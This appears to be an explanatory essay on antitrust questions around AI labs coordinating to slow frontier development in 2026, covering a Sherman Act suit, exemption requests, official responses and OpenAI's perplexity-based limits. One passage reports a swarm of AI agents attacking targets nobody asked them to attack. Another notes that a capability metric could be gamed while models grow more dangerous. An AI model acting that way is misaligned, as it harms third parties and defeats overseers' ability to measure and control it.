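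The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded favorably in public. The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support an international effort.

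The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs emphasize the order of events. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

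That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company may ask about the law in order to comply with it, and Altman was talking about beginning work on safety, which could mean sharing test results. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, since it shows that three of the four companies were in contact before the essay appeared. But what they discussed matters more than the fact that they talked, and only internal documents are likely to reveal it. The plaintiffs will get those documents only if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

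The claim against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the others. Lehane didn't name the company, so the allegation that it joined the agreement seems to rest mainly on Musk's public statements.

It is also unclear what the companies allegedly agreed to do. The public statements set no release date, no cap on capability and no penalty for a lab that went faster. In November, at least two of the defendants, Anthropic and OpenAI, still seemed to be competing hard to build the most capable model. The plaintiffs could reply that the models would have been better or arrived sooner without the agreement, but they would have to show by how much.

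Proving a loss is probably the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. Six days after the alleged agreement, almost no subscriber could have been deprived of an improvement. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the conduct. The order is the more realistic aim because a threatened injury is enough to justify one.

Two other consumer suits in California are discouraging for them. Car buyers claimed in the same federal court that German manufacturers had agreed for decades to limit innovation. The judge dismissed the case in 2020 because the alleged facts did not make so broad a conspiracy plausible, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The European Commission, however, fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding over diesel emissions technology. More recently, a California federal judge threw out the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users,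 who said that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case is a poor guide to *Buist* because it concerned a supplier's contract with a customer, not an agreement among competitors.

The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that any lab may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, and they don't say that the labs' safety concerns are fake. This position lets them avoid arguing about whether AI is dangerous, an argument that would help them little with a jury. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, in fact says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control safety.

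As of the day after the suit was filed, the defendants had not responded to requests for comment. By early December, there was no public report that any of them had formally answered the suit or that a court had ruled on whether the case may go forward.

### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts said

On November 17, 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which a panel of antitrust experts answered questions about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many of those would welcome guidance from the agencies. The Chamber didn't say who wrote each answer. It also chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions but may not represent the whole profession.

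Opponents of an exemption gave different reasons. One thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law, but admitted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own. A third pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, of which the boiler and conduit cases are examples.

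Several experts thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety work from a cartel. Another objected that this would require agencies or judges to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and antitrust officials aren't trained to do. The expert added that if safety could justify an agreement, other social goals might later do so too. This expert preferred guidance to a statute because an agency can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when the technology changes.

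In the published answers, only one panelist was open to an antitrust exemption, and that panelist would have accepted guidance instead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are blunter than anyone on the panel, calling the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse".

The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for incident reports and safety tests, since these are probably lawful already and labs mostly need reassurance. Guidance is less helpful for a delay or a cap. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the consumers in *Buist* from suing. One panelist, who favored such letters and opposed an exemption, also wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

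## The request for an antitrust exemption and Washington's answer

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked the government for an antitrust exemption that would let rival labs discuss safety without the discussions themselves causing legal trouble. The request was narrower than most of the replies suggested. Several officials responded as if he had asked for permission to run a cartel, partly because the essay also called for limits on how fast AI may advance, and competitors usually agree on limits by talking. By early December, Congress had not passed an exemption, and the labs had begun cooperating without one.

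### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

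His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, to check whether the lab was keeping its safety promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which raises no antitrust problem.

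The second step does raise an antitrust issue. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he wanted a narrow waiver for safety conversations, which governments would only have to permit, not join.

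If a waiver covered only conversations and the labs used them to agree on a delay, a customer could still sue over the delay. Amodei's request therefore made sense either as a way to begin safety work or as the first part of a larger request.

The labs may have asked for more in private. According to a Law360 summary, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond permission to talk and would be closer to what the second step requires.

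Even a broad American exemption would not protect the labs from competition law in Europe, where they also sell their models. Companies could once ask the European Commission to exempt an individual agreement, but Constantin points out that the EU abolished that procedure in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The Commission has since created a limited safe harbor for standards that competitors set together, but it covers only sustainability standards.

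### Cooperation without a waiver

Sam Altman backed Amodei almost at once, writing that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators work in its offices, use its equipment and publish their findings. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right."

Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the company then disclosed its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the talks were meant to "prioritize safety", a phrase that could cover anything from sharing test results to discussing release dates.

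These talks weaken the claim that antitrust law is preventing cooperation. Before the dispute, Felstead (2025) had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefits are demonstrable. Three of the largest labs were evidently willing to take some of that risk. A smaller lab with fewer lawyers might not be. The *Buist* suit, filed days after OpenAI's disclosure, gave all of the labs a reason to be more careful.

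In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says existing law gives the labs more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. He describes several routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He is probably right about tests and incident reports, but an agreement on pace is harder to fit into those routes.

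### The exemption in the defense bill

Some senators had tried to help AI companies before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed a version of that bill every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

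The effort seems to have involved both parties. Semafor illustrated Gold's report with photographs of Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on either side of the logo of Anthropic's Claude, though a picture is weak evidence of who sponsored the provision or of Anthropic's role, if any. The exemption appears to have been dropped during negotiations, since according to the headline senators only "sought" to add it. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still working on the defense bill in early December.

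The episode shows that a limited exemption was politically possible before the public argument began. It looked much less so by mid-September, when a few little-noticed lines in a defense bill had become a test of whether a politician trusted the largest labs. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reported that on September 15 two Republican senators criticized the idea of exempting AI companies so that they could discuss safety.

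### Why labs say they can't slow down alone

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers without making anyone much safer, because its rivals can still build the dangerous model. Employees of several labs described this pressure "not to unilaterally slow" in a statement they signed in July. Lawfare quotes one market-leading lab as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

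A hypothetical market with two labs shows the difficulty. The table gives one lab's annual profit in billions of dollars, minus what the lab expects accidents to cost it.

| | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 9 − 1 = 8 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| This lab races | 14 − 4 = 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other slows down, and 5 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and each gets 5, although each would have gotten 8 if both had slowed down. In this example, the race continues even if neither lab is greedy or indifferent to accidents.

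Two companies fixing prices face the same kind of incentives as the labs. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less when both do it. Antitrust law tries to keep them undercutting each other because customers benefit. The labs' case therefore also depends on the claim that racing harms the public more than it helps customers. That may well be true of models that can attack the internet, but the competitive pressure on the labs doesn't prove it.

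Verification raises the same difficulty, because cartels also need a way to check that their members comply. Each lab would want proof that the others were slowing down too, and Amodei calls outside evaluators the key to providing it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to break down when members can't detect one another's secret price cuts. Evaluators who were better at catching labs that cheat would make a pacing agreement more effective, whether its purpose was safety or profit.

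Labs can resist some of the pressure without an agreement. Anthropic admitted evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. But a lab loses few sales by admitting evaluators, while it could lose many by delaying for several months. The argument for coordination is strongest for delays, which are also the hardest kind of coordination to defend under antitrust law.

### Sacks's case for product liability

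David Sacks answered on September 13. Constantin reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He said that they were the frontier, so if they didn't want superintelligence they could "agree not to build it". Following that advice literally would require the waiver he opposed, because an agreement between rivals not to build a product falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act. He presumably meant that each company should decide for itself.

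Sacks also offered an alternative to coordination, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He objected to an approval process that would supersede liability. A lab that has to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to test the model properly, even if no rival does, and it can decide how long to wait before releasing it without asking a competitor or an official.

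His worry about approval has a precedent. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many state-law suits over their safety. If Congress created a similar approval process for AI models, a lab could use approval as a defense against lawsuits by people its model had harmed. Congress could avoid this by saying in the statute that approval doesn't prevent such lawsuits.

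Liability works less well for the disasters Amodei fears. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a delay that costs the lab $1 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. The delay would prevent $2.5 billion in expected damage, so it is worth the cost. But if the lab could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the delay would save it only $0.5 billion in expected damages, and the lab would do better financially by releasing the model on time.

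Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem if insurers were willing to cover such large losses. Liability also works slowly, because courts award damages only after the harm. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. Europe is moving faster, and from December 9, 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective but not that anyone was careless.

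Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example. That objection deserves an answer regardless of his other arguments, because if a lab's rivals and customers don't trust the evaluators, a promise to admit them won't reassure those rivals and customers that the lab has slowed down. An evaluator's funding, contracts with the labs and freedom to publish are all relevant to its independence.

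### Ferguson's suspicion and the "moat"

On September 15, Andrew Ferguson gave what Reuters called the first public indication of how the administration viewed the request. He said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic, and he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy.

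Ferguson was concerned about combining an antitrust exemption with regulation. An exemption alone might do little for the labs commercially, because a company outside their agreement could keep improving its models and take their customers. Regulation alone might keep that company out, but the existing labs would still compete with one another. Ferguson argued that with both in place, the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and the exemption would let the incumbents coordinate.

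This accurately describes how an AI cartel could last, but it does not show that the labs want one. A sincere agreement to slow down for safety would need the same two parts, because if four labs slowed down and a fifth did not, the fifth could still build the dangerous model. The other four would therefore want rules that applied to it as well. The details of those rules would be better evidence of the labs' motives than the combination itself. A rule that applied to any company once it reached a dangerous level of capability would be consistent with either motive, while a rule that cost small developers a lot and did little for safety would support Ferguson's suspicion.

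In October the administration took a similar position, calling the request "moat-digging", Law360 reported. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The term fits regulation that is expensive to follow better than the waiver Amodei described, since letting rivals discuss safety would not stop a startup from entering the market. The waiver could still hurt the startup if incumbents used their talks to write a standard that only they could meet.

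Sacks and Ferguson left the labs with few options. They opposed an exemption, which would let the labs coordinate privately, and were suspicious of regulation, which would make all the labs slow down without an agreement among them. Amodei pursued regulation anyway in his November plan for Congress. If Congress neither grants an exemption nor regulates, each lab can only slow down alone, which the labs say would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

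### Critics who want public rules

Other critics rejected an exemption because they wanted elected officials to make the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters.

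A leading company could gain from a slowdown that kept every company in the same order. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, though, the leader could lose, because lagging labs would have more time to catch up. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise explains why labs might accept a pause together that they would refuse separately, and why an antitrust enforcer would want to read the terms.

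Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but in October they proposed a way to structure safety talks until what they called "real leadership" arrives in Washington. This is more useful than a simple refusal, because the labs were already talking and the immediate choice was about the conditions for those talks. A public record, independent participants and a ban on discussing prices or release dates would make misuse easier to detect, whoever was in government.

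A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without protecting the leading companies from competition, according to Chen (2026) in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*. Their view matters in practice because any of them could still sue the labs if the Justice Department chose not to, and only an act of Congress could reliably stop them.

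### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police AI development themselves. Chen names Google, Meta and OpenAI among its backers. Trump called it a "constitution" and stressed that the industry would be "self-policing". When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

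Neither description settles the antitrust question. A promise doesn't have to be enforceable to count as an agreement under section 1, and most cartels rely on promises that no court would enforce. The president's approval doesn't make an agreement lawful either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials who had "winked at" such a program could not give the companies immunity.

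The antitrust risk depends on what the companies promised. If each told the government how it would test its own models, the accord resembles the carmakers' commitments to California and would be fairly safe. If they promised one another to hold back models, it would be much riskier, even with the president present. Trump could have given the signatories legal protection through the Defense Production Act, but that would have required formal findings and supervised meetings, a much stricter process than self-policing.

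Lina Khan dismissed the accord on ABC's *This Week* on October 4. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said. A decade earlier, she recalled, social media companies had argued that existing laws no longer fit their technology and had offered to police themselves. She wanted Congress to legislate instead, as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

Khan and Ferguson were therefore both wary of giving the largest labs more freedom to organize themselves, but Ferguson suspected the labs of wanting regulation, while Khan thought the accord was a way to avoid it. The labs can cite their public requests for regulation as evidence against Khan's comparison, though she could answer that a company may ask for rules in general and resist the ones that would burden it most.

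She was also skeptical of the FTC's new investigation into possible consumer harm by AI companies, saying the agency's chair had made plain that Trump alone decides what it does. On the same day, Trump formally announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a government task force to keep America in the lead. Less than a week earlier, he had asked the companies to restrain themselves, but his goal was still to win the race.

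### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the labs' most specific proposal so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want labs to agree on limits, rising over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

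OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. A model that always gave it a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might average one in four and have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

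This measure is attractive partly because a lab can calculate it for any model on the same text, but a better prediction score doesn't translate simply into a greater ability to attack a computer network. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at useful work without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

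Kaplan still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. A lab may publish such figures on its own. Publishing them also gives rivals a common measure of how far ahead Anthropic is, the kind they would need to monitor any joint limit.

OpenAI's proposal resembles an agreement on a cap, the kind of agreement labs would find hardest to defend under antitrust law. Its best feature is that each limit would end once a lab had shown adequate safeguards, which would make it more like a safety standard than a permanent restriction on output. Much would depend on who judged the safeguards. If the labs did, they could hold back a competitor's better model by calling it unsafe. Independent evaluators would reduce that danger, and a government agency acting under a statute would remove most of the antitrust problem.

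The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific version of the limits. The antitrust agencies had evidently given no general guidance by mid-November, when one expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel was still hoping for "prompt (!)" answers from them. Another expert thought guidance would be less political than an exemption passed by Congress, "even now, arguably".
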